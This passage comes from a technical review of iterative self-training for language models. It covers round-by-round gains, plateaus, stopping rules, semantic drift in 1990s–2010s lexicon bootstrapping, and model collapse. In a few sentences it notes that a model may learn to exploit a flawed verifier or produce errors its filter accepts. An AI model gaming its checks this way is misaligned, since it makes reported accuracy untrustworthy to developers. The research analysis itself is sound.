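- *B* is a constant that grows with the number of different models that training could produce.

The product *n* *V*<sub>*t*</sub> is the expected number of accepted answers. A better model gets more answers accepted, which shrinks the last term and raises the guarantee for the next round. But the number of accepted answers can't exceed *n*, so the last term never falls below *B*/√*n*, and the guarantee levels off.

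Suppose γ is 0.05 and *B*/√*n* is 0.2. If a model starts at 10% accuracy, its guaranteed accuracy rises to 32%, 60%, 69% and 71% over four rounds, and then stays there. The second round adds 28 points, more than the first round's 22, but the fourth adds only 2. If the model starts at 4%, the formula gives no guarantee. A model that starts at 80% is guaranteed only 73% after the next round, because filtering has few errors left to remove, while fitting a model to a finite sample still introduces some.

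In this example, the guarantee rises only if the model starts between about 5% and 71%. Sampling four times as many problems per round widens that range to between 1% and 84%. The guarantee is a lower limit, so a real model may do better and may keep improving after the guarantee stops rising. The theory assumes a correct filter and does not account for the loss of variety.

### Scores from round to round

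Liu and colleagues also trained six models for three rounds on the easy part of DeepMind Mathematics, a large set of generated problems. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.9 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 36.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.9 | 61.3 | 67.3 | 70.4 |
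| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.1 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.9 | 95.7 | 96.2 | 96.7 |

The two Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3-8B gained more in the second round than in the first, as they would if gains compounded, but less in the third. The strongest model lost two points in the first round and had not recovered them by the third.

On GSM8K, the two Llama models improved for one round and then fell below their starting scores, while the Qwen models gained between 2 and 5 points. These changes are more informative than the scores themselves, which were all low. Qwen2.5-7B started at 18%, although Zhong and colleagues' version of the same model started at 84%, so the two groups must have prepared or tested it very differently.

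Other loops have run on quite different tasks. Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite mathematical proofs that the Lean proof checker had already verified. They trained it separately for three goals: fewer steps, more independent subproofs, and fewer named lemmas. Lean checked each rewrite, and they trained the model with IRPO, mixing in examples from earlier rounds. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. They made the training pairs by inserting errors into the model's own answers or by pairing its majority answer with a different one.

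The next table adds Zhong and colleagues' results, averaged over three Qwen2.5 models on MedQA (medical exam questions) and GSM8K. HSIR, their method, reuses failed attempts and drops repetitive solutions.

| Loop and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, average accuracy (%) | 62.5 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 64.8 | – |
| ReST-EM, average accuracy (%) | 62.5 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.7 | – |
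| HSIR with fine-tuning, average accuracy (%) | 62.5 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 71.3 | – |
| IRPO, average accuracy (%) | 62.5 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 68.0 | – |
| HSIR with preference pairs, average accuracy (%) | 62.5 | 70.9 | 72.2 | 73.4 | – |
| Proofs, steps removed per proof | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
| Proofs, subproofs added per proof | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
| Proofs, lemma names removed per proof | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | – |
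| Image judge, VL-RewardBench (%) | 38.3 | 45.2 | 52.1 | 48.8 | 53.8 |
| Image judge, Multimodal RewardBench (%) | 49.9 | 51.9 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 53.9 |

STaR's average fell in the third round, while ReST-EM's rose in every round but by less each time. HSIR beat both, but most of its advantage came in the first round. After that, its fine-tuning version gained 2.2 points and ReST-EM gained 2.6, so the remedy for imbalance raised scores throughout but did not reduce the leveling off.

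The proof-rewriting scores peaked after two or three rounds. For two of the three goals, the second round again brought the largest gain. Ahuja and colleagues interpret the later decline as saturation. In their view, the model had learned the most common ways to improve a proof, and the remaining examples were narrower or noisier.

The image judge improved less smoothly. On VL-RewardBench, the second round of training raised its score as much as the first, the third lowered it by 3.3 points, and the fourth raised it to its highest level. On Multimodal RewardBench, which has 5,211 pairs of answers, the gains of 0.2 and 0.1 points in the second and fourth rounds are too small to distinguish from chance.

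### Training on easy problems first

If a loop levels off because it runs out of useful problems, harder ones might keep it going. Liu and colleagues compare two ways of spending the same budget on several difficulty levels. An easy-to-hard curriculum trains on one level per round, starting with the easiest, whereas the alternative draws an even mixture of all the levels every time. They prove that the curriculum has the better guarantee under certain conditions:

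- The starting model solves enough problems to learn from, but not so many that its guarantee would fall.
- Adjacent levels differ moderately. If they hardly differ, the order changes little, and if they differ a lot, a model fresh from one level solves too few problems at the next.
- The size of the difference is predictable, meaning that it varies little between levels or as the model changes.
- The number of problems per round is large enough. Close to a critical number, the range of starting models for which the curriculum provably helps shrinks very quickly.

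A better guarantee doesn't prove that the curriculum produces a better model. The proof also assumes that the ratio between a model's accuracies on adjacent difficulty levels stays within fixed limits throughout training. This means any large improvement on easy problems must carry over to harder ones, but whether it does is much of what a developer would want to find out.

The experiments mostly support the conditions. On the task of finding the shortest path through a network, the curriculum helped a small Llama model most when the model's accuracy at the second level was roughly 71% to 87% of its accuracy at the first. The curriculum usually began to beat the mixture at 2,000 to 3,000 problems per round.

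Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on ten kinds of problem from the easy, medium and hard parts of DeepMind Mathematics. For nine of the ten, the best schedule included problems from more than one level in every round. On one kind of addition and subtraction, a schedule that drew 87% of each round from its main level finished 17.1 points above an even mixture of levels, while completely separating the levels finished 10.6 points above it. For finding the nearest whole-number root, complete separation finished 6.6 points below the even mixture. The researchers left out kinds of problem on which the order made little difference, so these results overstate the benefit for a typical task.

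### Rising accuracy can hide losses

Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, tested whether higher accuracy means a model has improved more generally. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on commonsense questions, two mathematics benchmarks and programming. The first of five rounds used the datasets' own solutions, and later rounds used samples from the model being trained. Single-attempt accuracy usually rose, then leveled off or fell slightly after the fourth or fifth round.

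The best training method depended on how accurate the model was after the first round. On GSM8K, LLaMA-2-7B gained 12.3 points from fine-tuning on correct solutions and 6.9 from preference pairs. Mistral-7B, which started about 20 points higher, gained 7.1 from fine-tuning and 9.2 from preference pairs.

As accuracy rose, the models' solutions became less varied and the models did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Wu, Li and Liu call this "self-improvement reversal". The loss of variety fits the earlier finding that base models can overtake trained ones when both get many attempts.

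Zhong and colleagues' tests show how large the hidden loss can be. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with IRPO and tested it on both mathematics and medical questions:

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, IRPO | 91.4% | 92.0% | 91.9% |
| MedQA, IRPO | 52.6% | 48.4% | 41.3% |
| MedQA, HSIR with preference pairs | 53.5% | 53.6% | 53.5% |

The last two rounds of IRPO raised the mathematics score by less than half a point and lowered the medicine score by 11.3 points. A developer who looked only at GSM8K would have seen the gains level off but missed the drop in medicine. HSIR avoided this drop, so continued training does not always cause one.

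Damage can also appear within the task itself. When Ahuja and colleagues trained their model to use fewer named lemmas, the share of theorems for which it produced a valid rewrite fell from 75% to 46% by the second round, even as the average improvement rose. They attribute this to bolder edits, which bring larger gains when they work but break the proof more often.

### What extends the gains

The most direct way to extend a loop is to give it more problems. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with different numbers of problems per round, starting from 27.5% accuracy. With 600 problems, accuracy fell to 21.6% after one round and had recovered only to 23.5% after three. With 2,400, it reached 30.7%. Allowing up to 16 attempts at each problem instead of one raised the final score further, to 32.9%.

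The problems also have to get harder as the model improves. Lee and colleagues' addition networks kept improving for dozens of rounds because each round brought slightly longer numbers. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. Gains therefore typically level off after two or three rounds when a loop reuses one set of problems, but this isn't a general limit on self-training.

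Another way is to find more solutions to the hard problems already in the set, as Zhong and colleagues do by reusing failed attempts. For nearly 70% of the medical questions that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, at least one attempt had contained the right answer at some point. Some of these were probably lucky, since each question has only four options. Adding the rescued attempts to the training data raised Qwen2.5-1.5B to 44.5% on MedQA after one round. Prompting the model with the right answer, as STaR's rationalization does, reached only 41.6%, the same as ordinary ReST-EM.

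Keeping rare solutions preserves the variety that later rounds need, which is another reason to remove duplicates and cap the number of solutions per problem. Ahuja and colleagues drop very easy problems and combine new examples with older ones, so a useful rewrite from one round can still contribute to the next. Reusing old examples doesn't supply anything new, however, and their scores still peaked by the third round.

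### Saturation or a weak filter

A plateau can also mean that the filter no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that distinguishes the two explanations. They used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, judged each of its solutions several times and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected ones. For comparison, some rounds used the true answers instead. The starting model trained on puzzles with two or three people and was then given puzzles with up to eight.

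| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One self-judged round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Two self-judged rounds (best setting) | 74.2% | 46.9% | 20.3% | 43.3% |
| Three self-judged rounds (best setting) | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| One self-judged round, then one with true answers | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 53.2% |

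The model trained on its own judgements had almost stopped improving by the third round, and it still failed four out of five of the largest puzzles. Its last gain, 0.8 points, was smaller than the variation between repeated tests. But when Qi and colleagues used the true answers instead of the model's judgement in the second round, accuracy rose by 12.5 points. The model could still learn a lot from these puzzles, so its own judgement had limited its progress.

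Better self-judgement can close most of that gap. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma reached 52.8% when it gave itself feedback and revised its solutions over several turns, and 53.6% with true answers. One self-judged round raised the 1-billion-parameter version's score only from 7.8% to 8.4%.

Developers can run a cheaper version of this test by measuring Song and colleagues' generation-verification gap on a few hundred problems that have trustworthy answers and that the loop has never used:

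| All answers right | Accepted answers right | Likely cause of the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71% | The filter no longer discriminates |
| 70% | 99% | The filter works, but the remaining problems are too hard or training adds nothing new |
| 99% | 99% | The model has used up these problems |

In the first case, developers need a better filter, since adding problems would mostly add wrong solutions that the filter accepts. In the second, they should check how many problems have no accepted solution, then try more samples or problems of intermediate difficulty. In the third, only harder problems will help.

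The filter's acceptance rate can't replace this comparison, because it rises both when the model improves and when the model learns to produce errors that the filter accepts.

### When to stop

Ahuja and colleagues stop training when the improvement on a validation set falls, and keep the best saved model. Lin and colleagues stop when scores improve by less than 1%, in relative terms, over three consecutive rounds on either benchmark. Their rule waits longer, which matters because their judge's score fell in the third round before peaking in the fourth. However, they apply it to the same benchmarks they report results on. The best of several noisy scores is usually a little too high, so the final figure should come from problems not used to choose the model.

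A workable rule combines the useful parts of both:

1. Before the first round, set aside a validation set, a test set and some tasks unrelated to the training. The validation set should include problems harder than those in training.
2. After every round, save the model and score it on the validation set and the unrelated tasks, with one attempt and with many.
3. Stop if two rounds in a row fail to beat the best earlier validation score by more than chance would explain.
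4. Stop at once if the score on the unrelated tasks, or the score with many attempts, falls by more than an amount fixed in advance.
5. Among the saved models that meet the limit in step 4, choose the earliest one whose validation score is indistinguishable from the best, and run the test set once on that model.

Developers can judge whether a gain could be due to chance by counting the problems that only one of the two models solves. If the new model solves 60 problems out of 1,000 that the old one missed, but fails 40 that the old one solved, its accuracy has risen by 2 points. The standard error is about √(60 + 40) / 1,000, or 1 point, so the gain is barely convincing. If the two models differ on a tenth of the problems in each round, detecting a half-point gain would take about 16,000 problems.

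Choosing the earliest of several equally good models also limits the departure from human demonstrations, because a model can keep moving away from them after its accuracy stops rising. In the IRPO run on GSM8K, a 3-point limit on losses outside mathematics would have ended training after the second round. Choosing the earliest model would then have meant keeping the first-round one, which scored about half a point below the best in mathematics and had kept its medical knowledge.

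## Small errors that grow: semantic drift in early bootstrapping systems

Most of the loops described so far used the same filter in every round. In the 1990s, researchers who built dictionaries automatically from text used filters that changed, because the words accepted in one round set the criteria for the next. Accuracy in these systems often fell instead of levelling off. The same thing can happen today when a model judges its own outputs, or when developers retrain a reward model on those outputs.

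### Self-training before deep learning

The idea of self-training dates back to at least 1965, when Scudder analysed the error rate of a pattern-recognition machine that had no teacher and treated its own decisions as correct labels.

Thirty years later, Yarowsky, in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied self-training to words with two meanings. One was "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory and occurred 7,538 times in his texts. He labelled the 82 uses that occurred with "life" as living things and the 106 that occurred with "manufacturing" as factories. A classifier trained on these found further clues, such as "animal" and "equipment". He added the remaining uses that it labelled confidently to the training set and trained again. By the end, "plant growth" and "car" had replaced "life" and "manufacturing" among the strongest clues. Accuracy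 was above 96%.

Yarowsky's loop also used a regularity it had not learned from its own labels, that a word rarely has two senses in the same document. In 37,232 hand-labelled examples of ten words, a word that occurred more than once in a document had the majority sense for that document 99.8% of the time. In one document, the classifier had labelled a use of "plant" as a factory, and the loop corrected the label because the other uses referred to living things.

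Blum and Mitchell's co-training (1998) trains two classifiers on different parts of each example. To find the home pages of university courses, one classifier used the words on a page and the other used the words in links to it. Each labelled the pages it was most confident about, and both trained on the results. Starting from 12 labelled pages, they reached an error rate of 5%, compared with 11% without the unlabelled pages. Blum and Mitchell's theory assumes that either part is enough to identify a page, and that the two parts are independent once the right label is known. Under these assumptions, one classifier's mistakes act as random noise in the other's training data, but co-training offers no protection when both make the same mistake.

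### Mutual bootstrapping

Riloff and Jones (1999), in *Learning Dictionaries for Information Extraction by Multi-Level Bootstrapping*, built lists of words for categories such as places and weapons. Their method uses extraction patterns, which are phrases with a gap, such as "headquartered in X". To find places, they began with 1,500 news articles about terrorism and ten seed words, including "Bolivia", "city" and "region". The loop has five steps:

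1. Collect the patterns in the articles and the phrases that fill each gap.
2. Score every pattern by *R* × log₂ *F*, where *F* is the number of different phrases it extracts that match the dictionary, and *R* is *F* divided by the number of different phrases it extracts in total.
3. Choose the highest-scoring pattern that the loop has not used yet.
4. Add everything that pattern extracts to the dictionary.
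5. Return to step 2 with the larger dictionary.

The loop uses the dictionary to select the patterns that filter new phrases. In the fifth round it selected "shot in X", which extracted 12 phrases and scored 0.97 because five of them matched the dictionary. One of the five was Soyapango, a real place that the loop had added two rounds earlier. Without it, the score would have been 0.67. The pattern then added ten phrases to the dictionary, and five of them were not places: "head", "clash", "back", "air" and "left side".

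Suppose another pattern extracts "head", "back", "left side" and "chest". Before the fifth round, none of these phrases was in the dictionary, so the loop had no basis for choosing the pattern. After that round, three of the four are in the dictionary, and the pattern scores 1.19, the same score that "headquartered in X" had when the loop chose it first.

To limit the damage, Riloff and Jones added an outer loop. After each run of mutual bootstrapping, they kept only the five new phrases with the best support, mainly those that the most patterns had extracted. They discarded everything else and started again with the slightly larger seed list. They report the accuracy of the whole dictionary after every tenth round. Subtracting the earlier totals gives the accuracy of the newest entries:

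| Category | Rounds 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies (web pages) | 78% | 82% | 42% | 28% | 21% |
| Job titles (web pages) | 71% | 82% | 46% | 30% | 12% |
| Places (web pages) | 92% | 84% | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| Places (terrorism news) | 64% | 68% | 68% | 54% | 62% |
| Weapons (terrorism news) | 70% | 74% | 34% | 32% | 46% |

After 50 rounds, 46% of all entries in the company dictionary were correct, but only about a fifth of the latest ones were. Some of the decline may have come from running out of correct entries to add, rather than from earlier errors. That would help explain why the two place lists had the most accurate entries in the last ten rounds, since there are many places to find.

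The outer loop was still a clear improvement on earlier work. *A Corpus-Based Approach for Building Semantic Lexicons* (Riloff and Shepherd, 1997) added the five highest-scoring nouns to the seed list in each round, without review. Quality could fall rapidly once too many wrong words had become seeds, but about eight rounds usually worked well. For the weapons category, that method found 34 true members among 200 words, whereas Riloff and Jones found 124 among 244.

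### How drift starts and grows

Curran, Murphy and Scholz called this problem "semantic drift" in 2007. McIntosh (2010), in *Unsupervised discovery of negative categories in lexicon bootstrapping*, gives the example of a list of female first names that turns into a list of gemstones after the loop adds Ruby and Pearl.

Ruby and Pearl are women's names, so a person checking the list at that point would find no mistake. But "ruby" also appears in phrases such as "a ring set with X", and a loop that accepts this pattern will add "sapphire" and "emerald". These words lead the loop to accept more jewellery patterns, which add more gemstones.

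Yarowsky's bootstrapping loop corrected some of its own mistakes, so the claim in *Joint Bootstrapping Machines for High Confidence Relation Extraction* (Gupta, Roth and Schütze, 2018) that a single false entry contaminates all later rounds is too pessimistic as a general rule. The damage also depends on how many new mistakes each old one causes. Suppose a loop makes one fresh mistake per round, and each mistake from the previous round causes another half a mistake on average. The loop then settles at about two mistakes per round. If each mistake instead causes 1.5 more, the tenth round alone adds about 113.

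### Why the seeds stop mattering

Komachi and colleagues (2008) showed mathematically that drift can happen even when a loop scores every word and pattern consistently. They studied a simplified version of Espresso, a bootstrapping system that scores words and patterns. A pattern's score is the sum of the scores of the words it extracts, and a word's new score is the sum of the scores of the patterns that extract it.

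Suppose a collection of texts contains two words of interest. "Mary" fits two patterns and "Ruby" fits three, with one pattern in common. One round of scoring multiplies the pair of scores by a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). The diagonal entries count the patterns each word fits, and the other entries count the patterns the two words share.

| Round | Scores for (Mary, Ruby), starting from Mary | Mary's share | Scores for (Mary, Ruby), starting from Ruby | Mary's share |
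|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 100% | (0, 1) | 0% |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 67% | (1, 3) | 25% |
| 2 | (5, 5) | 50% | (5, 10) | 33% |
| 3 | (15, 20) | 43% | (20, 35) | 36% |
| 4 | (50, 75) | 40% | (75, 125) | 38% |
| Limit | – | 38% | – | 38% |

Even when Mary is the only seed, Ruby ranks higher from the third round on. Both columns approach the matrix's leading eigenvector, the proportions that another round of scoring leaves unchanged. The part of the scores in these proportions grows by a factor of 3.62 per round, while the part that still depends on the seed grows by a factor of only 1.38. The seed's relative influence therefore shrinks by about 62% each round.

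The same result holds for any number of words, as long as a chain of shared patterns connects them. The final ranking then depends on the texts, not the seeds, and favours words that fit many well-connected patterns, as ambiguous words like Ruby tend to do. Real systems keep only the best-scoring candidates and stop after a limited number of rounds, so they may never reach this final ranking, but they tend towards it.

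Komachi and colleagues propose remedies that keep the seeds in the calculation. One remedy adds up the scores from every round, giving later rounds less weight. If each round in the example counts a tenth as much as the one before, Mary gets 60% of the total score when she is the seed and 29% when Ruby is. This gives the starting point a lasting influence, as does the reference data that Ferbach and colleagues mix into every round.

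### Competing categories

A list of names is less likely to fill with gemstones if the loop builds a list of gemstones at the same time. Basilisk, which Thelen and Riloff introduced in 2002, ranks a word highly for a category if the evidence for that category is strong and the evidence for others is weak.

Mutual exclusion bootstrapping, the method of Curran and colleagues, is stricter. In *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* (2007), Murphy and Curran run a separate loop for each category, and a word or pattern selected for more than one category in the same round is added to none of them. The method assumes that every word has a single meaning. Murphy and Curran call this assumption "clearly false", since "French", for example, is both a nationality and a language, but they find that it still reduces errors.

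McIntosh and Curran's weighted version, described in *Weighted Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping for Domain Independent Lexicon and Template Acquisition* (2008), makes two changes. It breaks ties in favour of words and patterns strongly associated with the category, and keeps every accepted pattern in use so that general patterns cannot displace the precise ones from early rounds. They compared the three methods on ten biomedical categories, such as antibodies and tumours, using abstracts of medical papers. The table shows the precision (the share of entries that were correct) at each stage of the lists.

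| Method | Entries 1–100 | 101–200 | 201–300 | 301–400 | 401–500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basilisk | 78.4% | 71.0% | 66.9% | 67.6% | 69.5% |
| Mutual exclusion | 76.3% | 63.8% | 54.3% | 48.7% | 49.7% |
| Weighted mutual exclusion | 87.1% | 91.8% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 83.5% |

Strict exclusion did not prevent drift by itself, since the unweighted version fell below 50%. The weighting and the permanent patterns made the difference.

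All three methods also had help from the researchers, who added "stop categories", such as animals and body parts, only to catch words that would otherwise enter the wrong list. For the weighted method, these categories raised precision over the first 400 entries from 77.4% to 89.4%. A later system that McIntosh tested scored 68.6% over 1,000 entries without stop categories, 82.8% with one expert's set and 77.8% with another's. An expert had spent about 15 days on this kind of work. McIntosh therefore developed a method that automatically groups the words a loop rejects into stop categories, with results close to the experts'.

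### Varying the seeds and checking for drift

The choice of seeds can affect results considerably. McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, ran Basilisk and the weighted method with ten random sets of correct seeds. Precision over the first 100 entries ranged from 58% to 79% for Basilisk and from 79% to 94% for the weighted method. How well a seed set worked for one algorithm did not predict how well it would work for the other.

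They used this variation to reduce drift with a technique called bagging. They ran the loop once with hand-picked seeds, then drew 50 new seed sets at random from the first 500 entries it produced, favouring the earliest. They ran the loop again from each set and ranked words by how many of the 50 lists included them. A word that enters through one unlucky chain of patterns will appear in few lists and rank low, but a mistake that most of the runs share will still rank high.

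Their other remedy compares each candidate word with words already on the list, counting two words as similar if they occur in similar contexts. It rejects a candidate if its average similarity to the first 100 entries is less than a fifth of its similarity to the latest five. In the names example, "sapphire" might closely resemble the latest entries but have little in common with "Mary" and "Patricia".

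| Method | Entries 1–200 | Entries 401–600 | Entries 801–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mutual exclusion | 90.3% | 82.3% | 62.0% |
| With bagging | 92.9% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| With the drift check applied to the finished list | 90.2% | 82.3% | 62.1% |
| With the drift check applied in every round | 90.5% | 82.0% | 79.3% |

The same check had no effect when McIntosh and Curran applied it after the run, but added 17 points to the last 200 entries when they applied it during the run. A word rejected during the run cannot bring in others, so a check can miss many mistakes and still stop the growth. In the example where each mistake leads to 1.5 more, deleting half the mistakes as they occur leaves about two in the tenth round, whereas deleting half at the end leaves 57 of 113.

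With hand-picked seeds, the gains on the late entries were largest in the categories that had drifted furthest. For gene and protein mutations, precision on the last 200 entries rose from 33% to 92%. With random seeds, the check still raised the average for entries 401–600 from 66.8% to 73.1%, but it did not make up for poor seeds.

Gupta and colleagues instead tightened the conditions for accepting an entry. Their system looks for pairs of names with a given relation, such as a company and the company it acquired. It starts from example pairs and example phrasings and expands the two sets together so that each constrains the other. Across four relations, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true pairs found, from 0.74 to 0.87.

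### Human correction in NELL

Riloff and Shepherd suggested that a person could approve every new word before it became a seed, but did not test this. The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which Carnegie Mellon University started in 2010, showed why some human correction might be necessary. NELL read web pages continuously and learned hundreds of categories and relations at once. It combined several of the methods above, including competing categories and different kinds of evidence for the same fact.

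Carlson and colleagues reported in 2010 that NELL had collected about 242,000 beliefs in 67 days, with an estimated precision of 74%. Despite NELL's safeguards, precision fell from 90% for beliefs added in the first of three periods to 71% in the second and 57% in the third.

Tom Mitchell, who led the NELL project, described one cause of this drift to the New York Times. NELL had classified "Internet cookies" as a baked good. It had processed text about people deleting their Internet cookies, so when it found text about people deleting their files, it inferred that files were probably baked goods too. Mitchell corrected the original mistake and let NELL learn the category again. The team began reviewing the categories periodically and correcting obvious errors. Such corrections take little time if people catch the first mistake before it leads to many others.

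### What Yarowsky's algorithm optimises

Yarowsky tested his method without proving what it would converge to. Abney (2004) showed that several modified versions of it reduce a definite quantity in every round, or an upper limit on that quantity. He did not prove this for the original algorithm. The quantity is

−Σ<sub>*x*</sub> Σ<sub>*y*</sub> φ<sub>*x*</sub>(*y*) log π<sub>*x*</sub>(*y*)

Here *x* is a use of the word and *y* is a possible sense. φ<sub>*x*</sub>(*y*) is 1 for the sense the algorithm has assigned to *x* and 0 for the others, or equal for all senses if *x* has no label yet. π<sub>*x*</sub>(*y*) is the classifier's probability that *x* has sense *y*. Training the classifier lowers the quantity by fitting π to the labels, and relabelling lowers it by moving φ to the sense to which the classifier gives the highest probability.

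The alternation resembles the two steps of ReST-EM, but it uses no answer key. Abney's quantity measures only how well the labels and the classifier agree. If the algorithm could also relabel the seed examples, a classifier that confidently called every plant a factory would bring the quantity to zero, its best possible value. A developer who saw only the quantity fall could therefore not tell a successful run from one that had drifted. Yarowsky's good results depended on where the loop started and on how reliably nearby words indicate the sense.

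### Fixed verifiers and filters that learn

When an answer key or a proof checker wrongly accepts an output, the model may learn to exploit the flaw, but the set of outputs that pass stays the same. The meaning of "correct" can drift only if the filter itself learns, as in mutual bootstrapping, where an accepted mistake changes what passes in the next round.

Several current methods, including self-rewarding models, majority voting and R-Zero, have a learning filter, because the updated model supplies the verdicts in each round. The filter can learn even if the checking program never changes, for example if the model writes the unit tests.

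The eigenvector result does not apply directly to these systems. Komachi and colleagues' scoring is linear, so the influence of the seeds fades. In the self-rewarding example, each round squares the probabilities, so the model converges on whichever answer was most probable at the start. Neither process uses evidence about which answer is right, and more rounds only make the outcome more certain.

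Whichever kind of filter a loop uses, developers should measure the accuracy of the newest accepted outputs separately, since an average over all rounds hides a recent decline. They should compare methods over several starting points. They should also put checks inside the loop, because an output removed after training has already influenced the model.

A filter that learns needs one more test, in which developers set aside a few hundred outputs with trustworthy verdicts and run each round's filter on them. A fixed filter will give the same verdicts every time, apart from any randomness in the check itself. If a learning filter starts to accept wrong outputs that it used to reject, its standard has moved, even if the model's scores are still rising. The set should include borderline cases like Ruby and sapphire, because drift will show up there first.

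## Training on unfiltered output: loss of variety and the role of human data

A model can change even when its training loop has no filter whose standard could drift. Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and then of quality, when developers train models in succession on unfiltered model output. Random sampling is enough to cause it, even if the outputs contain no mistakes.

### Refitting a distribution to its own samples

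Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) show in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a model trained on unlimited samples from its predecessor has the lowest loss when it copies the predecessor exactly. Any change from the predecessor must therefore come from limited samples, imperfect training or the sampling settings.

In the simplest case, the model is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Each round draws 1,000 samples from the list and replaces every probability with that outcome's share of the samples. An outcome with probability 1/1,000 appears once on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, its new probability is zero, so it can't appear in any later round.

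An outcome that survives the first round can still disappear in a later one. The overall chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten. Its average probability across many runs stays at 1/1,000, because in the 16% of runs where it lasts ten rounds, it becomes about six times as common on average. Rare outcomes disappear even though the procedure has no bias against them, because an outcome can recover from a low probability but not from zero.

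Zenil and colleagues also calculate how fast overall variety falls. They measure variety as the chance that two independent draws differ, *V* = 1 − Σ *q*<sub>*i*</sub>², where *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of outcome *i*. With *N* samples per round,

E[*V*<sub>*t*+1</sub>] = (1 − 1/*N*) *V*<sub>*t*</sub>

With 1,000 samples, ten rounds remove only 1% of this variety on average, but the rare outcome has an 84% chance of disappearing. An average measure can therefore stay high even after most rare content is gone. If the rounds continue indefinitely with the same sample size, one outcome, determined by chance, eventually has a probability of 1.

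A sentence missing from the sample keeps some probability because a language model doesn't store a list of frequencies. Training on similar sentences can make the sentence more likely again. But common sampling settings also remove variety systematically. Suppose a model chooses between two words with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and developers sample at a temperature of 0.9. If training reproduces the samples exactly, the rarer word's probability falls to about 0.2% after ten rounds of sampling and training.

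### Replacing the original data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues coined the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint and published their results in *Nature* in 2024. They trained each model on the output of the one before, and the models lost the rare parts of the original distribution.

Vu, Reeves and Wenger consider full replacement impractical in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (2026). The published records of the Llama, GPT and Phi models suggest that developers reuse some old training data and add new material. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied this alternative and found that the error stays bounded if developers keep the original data and add each round's output to it.

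Estimating an average shows where the factor of π²/6 (about 1.64) in the bound comes from. Suppose the original data are 1,000 noisy measurements of some quantity, the model is their average, and its expected squared error is *v*. Each round generates 1,000 new measurements around the current estimate, with the same amount of noise.

If the new measurements replace the old ones, each round adds another error of size *v*, so the total after *t* rounds is (*t* + 1)*v*. If the developers keep everything, the newest batch makes up only 1/(*t* + 1) of the data. The older data still average to the previous estimate, so only the new batch's sampling error moves it, and that error enters with weight 1/(*t* + 1). Squaring the weight gives a total of

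*v* (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/(*t* + 1)²)

which never exceeds *v*π²/6. The table also shows a third scheme, close to the one that Vu and colleagues analyse, in which every training set gives equal weight to the original data and the newest output.

| Rounds of generated data | Replace | Keep everything | Half original, half newest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
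| 10 | 11 | 1.56 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 101 | 1.64 | 1.33 |

*Expected squared error, as a multiple of v*

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved their bound for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Vu and colleagues mention Dey and Donoho's claim that the bound holds for all models, but themselves apply the result only to generalised linear models, under assumptions about how the estimates behave in large samples. This much narrower class doesn't include the networks behind language models.

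In the example, although the error is bounded, keeping all the data leaves the squared error up to 64% higher than it would have been if the developers had stopped after the original data. The generated measurements contain no new information about the quantity, so they can only add noise.

Output from someone else's model can contain new information. Vu and colleagues analyse several developers who each train on their own private human data and a shared pool of generated text. Through the shared pool, a model can learn about a topic that is missing from its own developer's human data but covered in another's, so human data can influence a model whose developer never had access to them. The models also become more alike.

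### Language models trained on their own text

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested repeated training on unfiltered output with two OLMo-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote a billion tokens, either without a prompt or after 3 or 64 tokens of its original training text, then trained on them. Its average score on six benchmarks declined steadily but did not collapse, and after three rounds it was lower in every setting, by 0.9 to 2.2 points.

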